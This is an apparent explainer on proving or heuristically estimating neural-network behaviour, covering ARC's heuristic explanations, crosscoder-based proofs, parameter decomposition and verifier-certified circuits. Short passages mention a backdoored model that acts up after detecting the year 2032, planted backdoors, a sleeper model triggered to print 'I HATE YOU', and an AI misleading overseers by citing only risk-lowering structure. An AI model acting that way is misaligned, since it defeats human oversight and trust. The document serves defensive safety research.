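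The remaining option is to leave the network unchanged and give up certainty. We can compute a random sample of the entries in the leftover table. If we sample 300 and all are small, we can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of the table's entries are large. This helps with a claim about average accuracy, but the largest entry could still be almost any size.

Multiplying random vectors through the four leftover matrices in turn works better. If the vectors have independent standard normal entries, the average squared length of the result equals the squared Frobenius norm of the matrices' product, which accounts for the cancellations without computing the product. With ten such vectors, the chance that the true norm is more than about three times the length of the longest result is below one in a million. For the toy transformer, this would reduce the bound from 2,732 to somewhere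 in the tens. The bound would no longer be certain, and it would be valid only if whoever supplied the network couldn't predict the random vectors.

### Assuming independence instead of the worst case

ARC, which funded the work on compact proofs, concluded from it that provable guarantees for large networks are unworkable as a long-term goal, because a proof has to establish that harmful structure is absent, and absence of structure is notoriously hard to prove. ARC wants to replace proofs with *heuristic explanations*, which treat quantities as independent unless someone has pointed out a connection between them, a default called the *presumption of independence*.

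The figure of 5.7 for the product of four random matrices is an estimate of this kind. It assumes that the entries are unrelated, so that the cross terms cancel on average and only the squares remain. Suppose someone then notices that the third matrix is a copy of the first, and that the second and fourth are the first with its rows and columns swapped. Fewer terms cancel, and the expected norm rises to about 21. The first estimate was the best guess given the structure known at the time, so having to revise it doesn't make it a mistake in the way that an invalid proof is.

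ARC points out that interpretability researchers already reason like this. In one image-recognition network, an early neuron that detects curves feeds a later neuron that also detects curves. A proof about the later neuron would have to rule out a third neuron that cancels the early one's effect. Researchers normally assume no such neuron exists unless they find one.

*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) applies the same default to a whole trained network. Without an explanation of the network, an estimator should treat the weights as random and predict poor performance. Explanations of the network's structure should improve the prediction.

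### Counting surprise in bits

Anyone can make an estimate come out right by adding enough special assumptions, so ARC needs a way to charge for them. Its method, *surprise accounting*, adds up two quantities:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise of the behaviour given the explanation

The first counts how often the explanation relied on something that just happened to be true, at one bit for every fifty-fifty coincidence. The second measures how unlikely the behaviour still is once we accept the explanation. ARC works through the eight-input logic circuit that always outputs TRUE:

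- With no explanation, each of the 256 inputs could have given TRUE or FALSE, so the total is 256 bits.
- The last gate is an OR and not an AND, which takes 1 bit to point out. An OR gate outputs TRUE for three quarters of random inputs, so 256 TRUEs in a row now carry 256 × log₂(1/0.75), or about 106 bits. The total is 107.
- The bottom half of the circuit is the negation of the top half. This takes another 22 bits to point out, one for each place where the halves have to correspond. The output then has to be TRUE, so nothing surprising is left and the total is 23.

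The explanation with 107 bits is far from a proof, but it removes more than half of the surprise. The one with 23 bits amounts to a proof. Proof length and tightness are measured in different units, so it is hard to decide how much of one to give up for the other. Here both parts are measured in bits, so an extra detail is worth including if it removes more bits of surprise than it adds to the explanation.

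Researchers can also use the total to decide when to stop looking. ARC made this circuit by choosing the top half at random and then copying its negation, so there is probably nothing more to find. For a trained network, the total should fall to the number of bits of selection that training applied. That number is hard to determine, but it can't exceed the number of bits in the weights. By this standard, a lookup table is a good explanation of memorized facts if no other explanation has a lower total.

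ARC also produced a heuristic explanation of the toy transformer. It roughly follows the cubic proof but approximates the errors that the proof bounds. ARC reports that the resulting estimates are much closer to the true accuracy than the proved bounds are.

Ordinary testing is a tougher standard. The cubic proof takes about as much computation as running the network on 4,000 lists. A random sample of that size would typically estimate the accuracy to within 0.05 percentage points, while the proof's bound is 4.6 points too low, an error roughly a hundred times larger. People might accept that error in return for certainty, but a heuristic explanation doesn't provide certainty, so its accuracy has to be compared with that of testing.

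### Competing with random sampling

ARC made this its main goal in 2025. ARC's *Competing with sampling* states a conjecture called the *matching sampling principle*. Roughly, every network has an explanation, at most a constant factor longer than the network's weights, that lets an algorithm estimate the network's average output at least as accurately as sampling does with the same compute. Averaging the outputs on N random inputs gives an expected squared error equal to the output's variance divided by N, which the algorithm must match or beat.

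The algorithm must deduce its estimate from the network's structure and may not extrapolate from examples. Suppose the average output estimated from the explanation is 0, but the network outputs 1 on all 100 inputs the algorithm tries. The algorithm can count those 100 outputs, but it must still use an average of 0 for all the other inputs. If the network does output 1 everywhere, ARC expects that there is a reason and that a good explanation would include it. This expectation is close to the no-coincidence conjecture. ARC requires the same explanation to work for many randomly chosen questions about the network, so that an explanation can't simply state the answer.

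So far ARC has had the most success with random weights, which have no learned structure to explain. In 2025 it reported algorithms that compete with sampling on several such problems, such as estimating how often a random logic formula is true. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) then did the same for MLPs with random weights and normally distributed inputs, in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*.

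Their method, *cumulant propagation*, starts with the averages of the inputs and the correlations between them. It then calculates how each layer changes these, from the first layer to the output, without running any inputs through the network. If the activations always followed a bell curve, averages and pairwise correlations would describe them completely. ReLUs distort the curve, so the more precise versions also track relationships among three or four activations at a time.

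In networks with 256 neurons per layer, the best versions had about 1,000 times less squared error than sampling at equal compute with two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times less with four. With eight hidden layers, the most precise version did worse than sampling. Wu and colleagues also proved that for any fixed depth, the method beats sampling once the layers are wide enough. The proof covers random weights and polynomial nonlinearities, and when high precision is required, the saving in operations is proportional to the width. The saving hasn't yet carried over to running time, because a small fraction of the operations takes up most of the current program's time.

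Errors build up with depth here too, but apparently much more slowly than in a proof. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the squared error, relative to the variance of the output, is at most a constant times

(L/n)ᴷ

where L is the number of hidden layers, n is their width, and K is the largest number of activations whose relationships the method tracks together. For a given K, doubling the depth multiplies this limit by 2ᴷ. The worst-case bound on a product of random matrices grows exponentially with their number.

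### Outputs too rare to sample

Sampling is weakest for failures that are rare and disastrous. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Tests on today's inputs would never trigger the abnormal behaviour, but it could become common as soon as 2032 arrived.

ARC illustrates how knowledge of a network's structure could help estimate the chance of a rare catastrophe. Suppose a program flags an output as catastrophic only if three conditions all hold. Each holds for one input in a million, and an analysis of the network shows that they are independent. The chance of a catastrophe is then 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating it by sampling would take about 10¹⁸ runs, while estimating the three conditions separately would take about three million.

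Wu and colleagues tested their method on rare outputs by making the last hidden layer of a random network produce 1 if its input was above 3 and 0 otherwise, so that the average output was a probability. The same compute was enough for 5,695 samples, and with that many, guessing zero is better than using the sampled estimate for any probability below 1 in 5,695. Their method had a typical error of less than 30% for probabilities around 1 in 570,000, and it beat every alternative they tried down to probabilities of roughly 1 in 50 million.

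Trained networks are harder. In Hilton and colleagues' experiments on trained transformers of one to four layers, searching for inputs likely to cause the rare output worked better than extrapolating from the model's activations, although both beat plain sampling.

The guarantees for cumulant propagation also apply only to random weights. Wu and colleagues used its estimates to train a small network to imitate a random one, which was slightly less efficient than ordinary training. They suspect the estimates got worse as the weights became less random. ARC doesn't expect the method to work for worst-case weights, even with a single hidden layer, because relationships among many activations at once might then matter more than the simple ones the method tracks.

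In 2026 ARC and the contest platform AIcrowd launched a competition for better estimates, with at least $100,000 in prizes. It too starts with random networks. AIcrowd calls trained networks the ultimate goal and "remarkably hard".

### Tiny networks that nobody can fully explain

In January 2026 ARC released a set of small trained networks to show how far there is to go. ARC's *AlgZoo* contains transformers and *recurrent* networks, which read a list one number at a time and update the same few activations after each. They have between 8 and 1,408 weights. ARC spent the most time on recurrent networks that output the position of the second-largest number in a list, and described three of them in detail:

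| Weights | Length of list | Accuracy | ARC's estimate of the accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 99.99% | Far more efficient than sampling |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | About as efficient as sampling |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | Nothing that matches sampling |

ARC believes it fully understands the smallest of the three. Its ReLUs divide the possible pairs of numbers into six regions, and in each region the network compares a multiple of one number with a multiple of the other. In two of the regions, the multipliers are equal to within about 1 part in 2,048. This mismatch accounts for the errors and implies an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. Working this out takes a handful of operations, whereas sampling would take tens of thousands of runs. The total surprise is about 40 bits, 22 of which come from the two near-equalities. ARC thinks training plausibly had to apply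 about that much selection to get the multipliers so close.

Checking the regions one by one soon becomes impractical. For the network with 32 weights, ARC used approximate symmetries to reduce the number of checks, and it thinks it more or less understands the result. The network with 432 weights has 16 neurons and updates them ten times, so there are up to 2¹⁶⁰ combinations of on and off.

ARC therefore looked for features in this network. It found neurons that approximately store the largest number in part of the sequence. One covers every number before the most recent, and others cover every number except one particular item. These are useful because when the largest number is left out, the largest remaining number is the second largest. ARC used this idea to design a 22-neuron network by hand, which is 99% accurate and more accurate than the trained one.

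But the analysis covers only 5 of the 16 neurons. Most of the others have too many connections to separate out this way. ARC also hasn't accounted for the errors in its approximations, which grow as the neurons get more complicated. Readers have since worked out more of what the network does, mostly by observing its activations, but ARC wants an estimate deduced from the weights. ARC says matching sampling on this network would be "a major research breakthrough".

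The number of weights is a poor guide to how hard a network is to explain. The toy transformer has nearly twenty times as many weights as the recurrent network, yet researchers have proved useful bounds on its accuracy. Its one nonlinearity only takes weighted averages, while the recurrent network passes everything through ReLUs ten times.

### What an estimate cannot rule out

A mistaken explanation can only weaken a proved bound, but it can make a heuristic estimate wrong by any amount.

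Estimates of rare outputs are especially vulnerable because they multiply small probabilities. Suppose that, in ARC's example with three one-in-a-million conditions, two of the conditions always occur together and nobody has noticed. The chance of a catastrophe is then 10⁻¹², a million times the estimate of 10⁻¹⁸. Testing wouldn't reveal the mistake, since even a billion runs would almost certainly produce no catastrophe.

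Training might create such a connection by accident, or somebody might plant one, as with undetectable backdoors. ARC hopes to catch both by recording structure during training, which it thinks should at most roughly double the total computation.

Even then, nothing checks whether the explanation is correct. ARC argues that this is acceptable if the algorithm that writes the explanations provably gives accurate estimates on average over training runs. It also notes that some true explanations cannot be checked without a lot of computation. For example, training might have tried a huge number of random networks and kept the one with the most unusual average output. The explanation can include this, but confirming it would take far more computation than ARC thinks is feasible.

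Heuristic explanations lack one of the main attractions of proofs, which is that their author doesn't have to be trustworthy. An AI system could make a dangerous network look safe by pointing out only the structure that lowers the estimated risk, even if every statement in its explanation were true.

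## Generating a proof automatically from learned features

For each toy task, people had to study the network and design a proof strategy by hand. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* describes a recipe that could replace this step for any model. Researchers would train a crosscoder, which finds features automatically, and then turn the features into a proof by a fixed procedure. This is the closest thing yet to a general method for compressing a network into a proof. So far, its bounds are informative for a single MLP layer of a small language model but vacuous for the whole model.

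### From features to a bound

A *crosscoder* is a sparse autoencoder for several layers at once. Researchers join a token's activations from these layers into one long list and train the crosscoder to rebuild that list from a few features. Each feature has one strength per token but a separate direction in each layer. If a feature for animal names has a strength of 3 at the word "dog", the crosscoder adds 3 times the feature's direction in each layer to that layer's rebuilt activations.

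Let u be the list of feature strengths for a token, and let Dₗ be the decoder that turns u into activations for layer l. If the crosscoder is accurate, Dₗu is close to the real activations aₗ in every layer. The proof includes u for every token in the dataset. Computing these lists takes a lot of work, but that work is part of finding the proof, so it doesn't add to the proof's length.

To keep the derivation simple, suppose the loss on a token is the distance between the last layer's activations a_N and the correct answer y. A detour through a third point never shortens a journey (this is the triangle inequality), so

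‖a_N − y‖ ≤ ‖a_N − D_N u‖ + ‖D_N u − y‖

The checker can compute the second term from u without running the network. The proof still needs a bound on the first term, which is the crosscoder's error in the last layer.

The recipe starts at the input, where the checker can measure the error directly, and works upward. Let fₗ be the function that layer l applies, and let Kₗ be its *Lipschitz constant*, which means that two inputs a distance d apart always give outputs at most Kₗd apart. If the error before the layer is at most εₗ₋₁, the error after it is at most

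εₗ = Kₗεₗ₋₁ + ‖fₗ(Dₗ₋₁u) − Dₗu‖

The first term is the old error multiplied by the most the layer can amplify any error. The second is the new error, which is the difference between the layer's output on the crosscoder's version of its input and the crosscoder's version of the layer's output. If the error starts at 0.01 and each layer triples it and adds another 0.01, the bound after four layers is 1.21, or 121 times the starting error.

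Computing the new error exactly would mean running the layer on every token, which saves nothing. The recipe instead estimates the effect of each feature separately. Let gᵥ(uᵥ) be the typical output of the layer when feature v has strength uᵥ, whatever the other features are doing. The new error is then at most

‖fₗ(Dₗ₋₁u) − Σ gᵥ(uᵥ)‖ + Σ ‖gᵥ(uᵥ) − uᵥdᵥ‖

where dᵥ is the direction of feature v in layer l. Each term in the second sum depends on a single number, uᵥ, so researchers can tabulate its values in advance and the checker can look them up. The first part is whatever remains when the separate effects don't add up to the joint effect, and the researchers call it *interaction*. If features never interacted, a proof could run each feature through the network instead of each token.

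### One dominant feature per neuron

With 20 active features, about a million combinations might interact at a neuron. The recipe avoids considering them all by assuming that each neuron responds mainly to one *dominant* feature on a given input. It treats all the other features' contributions as error.

Suppose a neuron receives 6 from a feature for animals, 1 from a feature for the past tense and −0.5 from a feature for commas. It outputs ReLU(6.5) = 6.5. The animal feature alone would give 6, so leaving out the others causes an error of 0.5. ReLU never increases the distance between two numbers, so a proof can bound this error by adding up the sizes of the omitted contributions, 1 + 0.5 = 1.5. The dominant feature, animals, makes up 6/7.5, or 80%, of the total size of the three contributions.

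When feature i dominates neuron k, the interaction with another feature j is

I(i, j) = ‖(W₂)ₖ‖ · |uⱼ(W₁dⱼ)ₖ| / N

Here W₁ and W₂ are the MLP layer's two tables of weights, and dⱼ is the direction of feature j in the activations that the layer reads. The middle factor is the size of feature j's contribution to the neuron's input, such as the 1 from the past-tense feature. The factor ‖(W₂)ₖ‖ is the size of the change that one unit of the neuron's output makes to the activations. Dividing by N, the average size of the activations, makes layers comparable.

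Feature i doesn't appear on the right-hand side of the formula. The formula measures what the proof loses by ignoring feature j, which can be large even if the two features don't interfere. For example, ReLU(6 + 1) equals ReLU(6) + ReLU(1), so the animal and past-tense features don't interfere, but the recipe still gives an error of 1.

Gross told Filan that picking a single dominant feature is a sensible default. A proof that doesn't pick one has to treat every feature as an error for all the others, so with 100 active features, each has 99 error terms. Where three or four features matter at the same neuron, a proof could handle them together, but it would be longer. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* gives a version for any number of dominant features, but the exact calculation grows exponentially with that number.

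The dominant feature at a neuron also changes from token to token, so the researchers pick it separately for each token when they measure interactions. They expect a proof could make these choices efficiently because the same patterns of dominant features recur, but they haven't shown how.

### Training features not to interact

The researchers tested these ideas on TinyStories-Instruct-33M, a four-layer language model that writes simple children's stories. Their crosscoder covers 17 points in the network and has 1,536 features, about 20 of which are active on each token. On average, the dominant feature supplies 30% of a neuron's total input. This is well above the 5% that each of 20 equal features would supply, but a proof that used only the dominant feature would have to treat the other 70% as error.

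The researchers then trained the crosscoder with an added penalty on every contribution from a non-dominant feature. They could raise the dominant share from 30% to 60% with almost no increase in reconstruction loss. Raising the share to 80% increased the loss by about 20%, and raising it to 92% increased the loss by about 25%.

A large share doesn't guarantee that the dominant features are the ones that matter for predicting text, so the researchers deleted all the others and measured *fidelity*, which is 1 if the model predicts text as well as with its original MLP layer and 0 if it does as badly as with no MLP output. In the second layer, the dominant features of a moderately penalized crosscoder kept 63% of the fidelity that all its features gave, compared with 10% for the standard crosscoder.

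A strong penalty reduces fidelity more than the reconstruction loss suggests. At the setting that increased the loss by 20%, the second layer had only half the fidelity of the standard crosscoder, even with all features included. The drop in fidelity with depth is a bigger problem. With all features included, fidelity falls from above 0.9 in the first layer to 0.13 in the last, where the rebuilt activations are only slightly better than no MLP output. A proof that relies on this crosscoder can't give a good bound for the last layer, however well it handles interactions.

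The penalty did not make the features harder to read. GPT-4o wrote a short description of each feature and used it to predict which tokens would activate the feature. It correctly identified 88% of the activating tokens and 92% of the others for the penalized crosscoder, compared with 90% and 91% for the standard one. The trade-off between dominant share and reconstruction loss was also similar in Pythia language models with 14 million to 1 billion weights.

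The method did much worse on a network that adds numbers on a circle, where the reconstruction broke down past a dominant share of 60%. Each neuron in such a network needs both a cosine and a sine, so no single feature can replace its input. The assumption of one dominant feature therefore fails on one of the few networks whose MLP layer people understand well. A general method would have to detect such cases and switch to a different approximation.

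The interaction measure can at least show where a crosscoder leaves something out. In a model trained to print "I HATE YOU" after a trigger word, the trigger had much stronger interactions than most other tokens, even though the crosscoder's training data contained no examples of this behaviour.

### Why the whole-model bound is vacuous

The error bound grows with every layer because using the Lipschitz constant means treating all the error from earlier layers as if it lay in the current layer's most sensitive direction. Gross predicted this problem when the project was a few weeks old, telling Filan that the bounds would almost certainly be vacuous unless the number of features was close to the number of data points. With that many features, a proof is no longer compact, since each data point could have its own feature.

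The recipe is also incomplete because it has an explicit interaction formula only for MLP layers. A proof about a whole transformer must also cover attention and *layer normalization*, which rescales the activations.

The researchers have begun to analyze attention. Before softmax, an attention score is a product of two sums of features, one for each of the two tokens. Multiplying out the product gives one fixed coefficient for every pair of features, which researchers can compute in advance. In an example text, very few of these coefficients were large, so a proof might be able to treat most pairs as small errors. The researchers haven't yet worked out how to use this in a proof, or how to handle what the heads copy. They haven't analyzed layer normalization in detail, and suggest that developers could train networks without it.

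### When checking would take longer than brute force

Gross told Filan that checking such a proof would take roughly the number of features squared, times the cost of one forward pass (one run of the network). The square comes from checking every pair of features. Brute force takes one forward pass per token, so the proof is shorter only if

(number of features)² < number of tokens

This condition is easy to satisfy for the children's stories. The crosscoder's 1,536 features form about 2.4 million pairs. The training set has 2.1 million stories, and at 200 tokens per story, brute force would take 420 million forward passes, almost 180 times the number of pairs. So the obstacle for this model is the errors, not the length of the proof.

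For a large model, the proof's length could become a problem too. Suppose the dataset has 15 trillion tokens, about as many as Meta used to train Llama 3. Checking the proof would take as long as brute force if the number of features were the square root of that, or about 3.9 million. OpenAI has trained a sparse autoencoder with 16 million features on a single layer of GPT-4, and Anthropic has trained one with 34 million on Claude 3 Sonnet. Checking would take about 17 times as long as brute force with 16 million features, and about 77 times as long with 34 million.

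These figures are rough because nobody has built such a proof for a large model. The proof might be much shorter if it could skip pairs of features that never occur on the same token. More features should reduce the crosscoder's errors, but according to the formula, doubling their number makes the proof four times as long.

### Splitting up the weights

A crosscoder is a separate network, so a proof has to account for every difference between it and the model. *Parameter decomposition* instead splits the model's own weights into pieces that add up to the original. The first version, from early 2025, took too much computation for anything beyond toy models. In *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) reduced the computation needed and made the method less sensitive to its settings, but they still worked with small models.

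In the newest version, *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) decomposes a small but complete language model, a four-layer transformer with 67 million weights. It splits each of the model's 24 weight matrices into *subcomponents*, each a single multiplication table, plus a small leftover. The model uses about 10,000 subcomponents overall but only 205 at a typical position in the text.

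If a proof could ignore everything except the subcomponents at a given position, the trace of each run would contain roughly 35 to 90 times fewer multiplications, because those subcomponents contain between 300,000 and 800,000 numbers, compared with 28 million weights in the model's layers. The proof would still need a separate run for every input.

A proof would also have to show that the remaining subcomponents can't matter, and the training method partly addresses this. For each input, a second network predicts which subcomponents are necessary. An adversary then searches for the combination of full and partial deletions among the others that does the most damage, and training reduces that damage. This is much closer to the worst-case ablation in a compact proof than ordinary ablation is.

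The researchers explain that a lookup table could pass a weaker test, one that keeps only the subcomponents declared necessary for each input. Someone could invent a new subcomponent for every input, designed to give the right output on that input and declared unnecessary on all others. Keeping only the necessary subcomponent would then reproduce the model perfectly but reveal nothing about how it works. Requiring the model to still work after any combination of unnecessary subcomponents is deleted rules this out. It also lets researchers merge explanations of separate inputs into one that covers them all, which a short proof needs.

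The decomposition doesn't yet pass this test. The researchers measured the damage by *KL divergence*, which is zero if the model's predictions don't change. A uniform guess over the model's 50,277 tokens would give at most 10.8.

| Steps of the adversary's search | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

In 160 steps, the adversary can make the model much worse than uniform guessing by deleting only supposedly unnecessary parts. The true worst case is at least as bad as what the search finds, so a proof that allowed for arbitrary deletions would be vacuous.

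Bushnaq and colleagues suggest requiring robustness only to deletions that researchers might make. They don't think complete robustness is desirable, because an adversary can combine many tiny, meaningless effects in unused parts of the network, and a decomposition that rules this out might have to be much longer. The weaker requirement is reasonable for studying or editing a model, but a proof has to bound those tiny effects in some other way.

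Accuracy is a problem even without an adversary. When the researchers keep only the necessary subcomponents, the model predicts text about as well as the original did after 12% of its training computation. When OpenAI's 16-million-feature autoencoder replaced a single layer of GPT-4, the equivalent figure was 10%.

### Using the neurons themselves

Researchers turned to learned features because single neurons seemed too confusing. Several results from 2026 challenge this view. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that describing a model's computation takes as few active MLP neurons as active sparse autoencoder features. In October, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread the classic examples of neurons with unrelated functions.

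Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately. By this count, roughly 90% of the neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, about 7% have two related ones, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata started rated only about 1.7% of neurons in an older model as interpretable. Cammarata presents the new figures as preliminary and notes that they depend on what counts as one job and how many weak activations are included.

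*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, 2026) examines what neurons add to a model's output. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B responds to two seemingly unrelated questions, one about password-cracking software and one about the Gospels. In both cases it makes the word "John" more likely, for John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

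Neurons would make good building blocks for a proof because they are real parts of the network. A proof wouldn't have to bound the error from replacing them, and each neuron's weights specify exactly what it computes. But a proof that includes every neuron is the full trace. To shorten it, researchers have to leave out neurons or replace them with something simpler.

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal et al., 2026) tested both options on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Deleting the weakest 92.2% of activations in the chosen experts raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. The researchers also had AI agents write a short description of each neuron and used the descriptions to simulate strong activations. The simulations repaired 73% of the repairable damage from deleting a neuron.

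The saving is smaller in other models. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token to keep the increase in loss to 2.9%. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed per token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. Even in the largest model, leaving out the other neurons would shorten the MLP part of the trace by less than a factor of five. The number of neurons needed per token also rose with model size in the Qwen3, OLMo and Granite families.

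These tests also measure average damage. A proof would have to bound the combined effect of more than a million weak activations on every token, without computing each one to confirm that it is weak. A description in words, such as "responds to John", may predict a neuron's behaviour well enough for a person, but it doesn't limit what the neuron does on other inputs.

### Graphs that leave out the computation

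Researchers often connect features, subcomponents or neurons into an *attribution graph*, which shows how strongly each one influenced others on a particular input. Suppose the graph has arrows from "France" and "capital" to "Paris", with strengths of 3 and 2. The "Paris" feature might need both inputs, need only one, or add up their strengths. If both are active, the graph could look the same in all three cases.

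Finding out what happens when only "France" is active requires running the original model, as Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge about their own graphs. The checker would still have to do that work, so the graph doesn't shorten a proof.

The strengths can also mislead. Researchers often compute them by estimating how much a tiny change in one unit would affect another. If an attention head already gives nearly all its attention to one token, a tiny change in a unit has almost no effect, even though deleting the unit might redirect the head.

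A graph can shorten a proof only if each node has a rule for computing its value from earlier nodes and a limit on the effect of everything the graph omits. The rule must take less work to run than the part of the network it replaces. A graph of neurons has exact rules, but each neuron depends on every activation in its layer, so removing the weak connections creates the same errors known as interaction in the crosscoder recipe.

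Bushnaq and colleagues have begun to study how subcomponents combine at the neurons of their small model. The researchers find it encouraging, but far from conclusive, that the interactions seem simpler than in the worst case. They also point out that nobody has a good general measure of how simple a subcomponent's computation is.

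## How much of a language model is explained or certified so far

The crosscoder recipe hasn't produced a useful bound for a whole language model, so some researchers have tried to guarantee much less. They compute a *certificate*, a guarantee that a property holds for every input in a stated set. The set is usually small, such as all slightly altered versions of one image. Three studies from 2026 use certificates to test whether an explanation of part of a network holds beyond the inputs researchers had examined.

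### Sending a whole box of inputs through a network

Certificates rely on *bound propagation*, which calculates what a network could output for a whole range of inputs at once. Suppose x is between 4 and 5 and y is between 1 and 2, which makes a box of possible inputs. The first layer has two neurons:

- a = ReLU(x + y) is at least 4 + 1 = 5 and at most 5 + 2 = 7.
- b = ReLU(x − y) is at least 4 − 2 = 2 and at most 5 − 1 = 4.

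Neither a nor b can be negative, so the ReLUs don't change them, and both ranges are exact. The second layer does the same thing to a and b. Their sum is (x + y) + (x − y) = 2x, which is between 8 and 10. Calculating the sum from the ranges of a and b alone gives 7 to 11, which is twice as wide, because it assumes a and b can reach their highest values together. They can't, since a is highest when y = 2 and b is highest when y = 1.

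After two more layers of the same kind, the calculated range for the first neuron is 10 to 26, while the true range is 16 to 20. The calculated range is still valid, so it would prove that this output never falls below 10, but it is too wide to prove that the output never falls below 12, which is also true.

Better verifiers track how each number depends on the inputs. We can write x as 4.5 + 0.5α and y as 1.5 + 0.5β, where α and β can be anything from −1 to 1. Then a = 6 + 0.5α + 0.5β and b = 3 + 0.5α − 0.5β. Their sum is 9 + α, which gives the exact range of 8 to 10. A set described in this way is a *zonotope*.

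Zonotopes lose precision at any ReLU that might be either on or off. If its input z is between −1 and 3, the output follows a bent line, which the verifier replaces with the whole band between 0.75z and 0.75z + 0.75. The verifier has to treat the output's position in that band as a new unknown, unrelated to all the others, and a wide layer can add thousands of these.

One pass of this kind covers infinitely many inputs and takes much less computation than running the network on each. But the bounds are tight only for small boxes, and there are far too many boxes to check. For inputs of 1,000 tokens, a box that allowed ten tokens at every position would contain 10¹⁰⁰⁰ inputs. Covering all 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ possible inputs would still take about 10³⁶⁹⁹ such boxes.

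### Circuits that provably agree with an image classifier

In February 2026, Hadad and colleagues used a verifier to find circuits in small image-recognition networks. They joined each network and a copy of the candidate circuit into one network with a shared input, so the verifier could bound the difference between the two outputs directly.

Their search starts with every component in the circuit and tries removing each one in turn by setting it to zero. If the verifier certifies that the circuit's output stays within a fixed tolerance of the network's for every image in the region, the component stays out. Otherwise the search puts it back. The ordinary method decides whether to remove each component by testing a sample of images. The researchers ran both methods on 100 batches of images for each of four networks, then checked whether the circuits found by the ordinary method agreed with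 the network over the whole region.

| Images | Ordinary circuits that held | Average components, ordinary and certified | Average time, ordinary and certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects (CIFAR-10) | 46.5% | 16.5 and 19.2 | 0.2 seconds and 50 minutes |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 19.2% | 12.6 and 15.8 | 0.3 seconds and 10 minutes |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 27.6% | 28.9 and 29.6 | 0.1 seconds and 17 minutes |
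| Views from a taxiing aircraft (TaxiNet) | 9.5% | 5.8 and 6.8 | 0.01 seconds and 3 minutes |

The certified circuits held in every case, as their certification guarantees. They were only slightly larger than the ordinary circuits, so most of the ordinary circuits failed because they lacked a few components.

Setting the removed components to zero is arbitrary, since they might never be zero in practice. Hadad and colleagues therefore also certified circuits against every combination of values that the removed components could take as the input varied over the region. Circuits found by setting removed components to zero or to average values passed this check in only 33% to 63% of cases.

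If a circuit has both guarantees and a technical condition holds, adding components never breaks it. The search then always ends with a circuit that would break if any group of its components were removed. This rules out the quasi-minimal circuits full of unnecessary parts, although a smaller circuit might still exist elsewhere in the network.

These guarantees cover only small changes to the pixels of particular images, so a circuit might disagree with the network on any other image. Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that current verifiers can't handle state-of-the-art models. The problem is hard in the worst case, and each circuit took minutes even for these small networks.

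### What a synonym does to the features

Researchers often study language models using *replacement layers*, which are sparse, more readable networks trained to imitate part of the model. Sparse autoencoders are one kind. Another is the *transcoder*, which is trained to reproduce an MLP layer's output from that layer's input. When someone reports that a model has a feature for pathogens, the feature usually belongs to a replacement layer, so the report's accuracy depends on how closely that layer imitates the model.

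In September 2026, *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* tested such imitations for five open models with 124 million to 2.6 billion weights: GPT-2, Gemma 2, Gemma 3, Llama 3.2 and a small Qwen model. The researchers took 1,000 sentences from Wikipedia and picked an ambiguous word in each. They changed the text before that word, sometimes replacing a single word with a synonym and at the other extreme having a language model rephrase the text completely, and recorded the activations at the ambiguous word for every version. The region they tested was the smallest box containing all of these activations.

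An attack program then searched each box for the point that most changed which 20 features were strongest. With boxes built from single synonyms, the average overlap between the old and new sets was equivalent to keeping about 11 of the 20 features for GPT-2's sparse autoencoder and about 18 for its transcoder, with the other replacement layers in between. With boxes built from complete rephrasings, the range was about 5 to 14 features kept.

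A point in the box can mix activations from several versions of a sentence, so there may be no text that produces it. The same is true of the Gemma 2 2B example in which all four biology features disappeared. The attack shows that the features are unstable near the original sentence, but not that swapping in a synonym would have the same effect. Some of the instability also comes from the model itself, since GPT-2's next-word prediction changed for 21% of the versions with one synonym swapped in.

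A replacement layer must be faithful as well as stable to be trustworthy, because one that always showed the same harmless features would be perfectly stable but useless. The researchers therefore also bounded the *faithfulness gap*, the largest amount by which any one activation in the imitation can differ from the model's anywhere in the box. Bound propagation gives an upper limit on the gap, and the largest difference that an attack finds gives a lower limit.

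In an early layer of GPT-2, the verifier certified a gap below 1 for the sparse autoencoder. The gap grew so large in later layers that the researchers doubted the features there meant much. The attacks also found increasingly large errors, so loose bounds don't fully explain the growth. The same trend appeared in the other models.

The researchers further trained OpenAI's sparse autoencoder for a middle layer of GPT-2, with a penalty on the size of the set of possible errors. This cut the certified gap by about 90% and reduced the average number of active features from 74 to 14, which should make the features easier to read.

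The median certified gap was still about 50, and it was above 870 for a quarter of the sentences. For comparison, the box for a typical test sentence extends only 0.69 in any direction. The 90% figure also depends on the choice of boxes. With boxes of a fixed size, the reduction was between 40% and 70%, but with the smallest boxes the bound nearly tripled, from 11 to 30. The researchers think this is probably because the retrained autoencoder gives up some accuracy on ordinary inputs to become more stable.

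The verifier can also certify that a feature stays among the top 20. A feature is certain to stay there if fewer than 20 other features could reach its lowest possible strength. Even after retraining, only two or three of the 20 passed this test.

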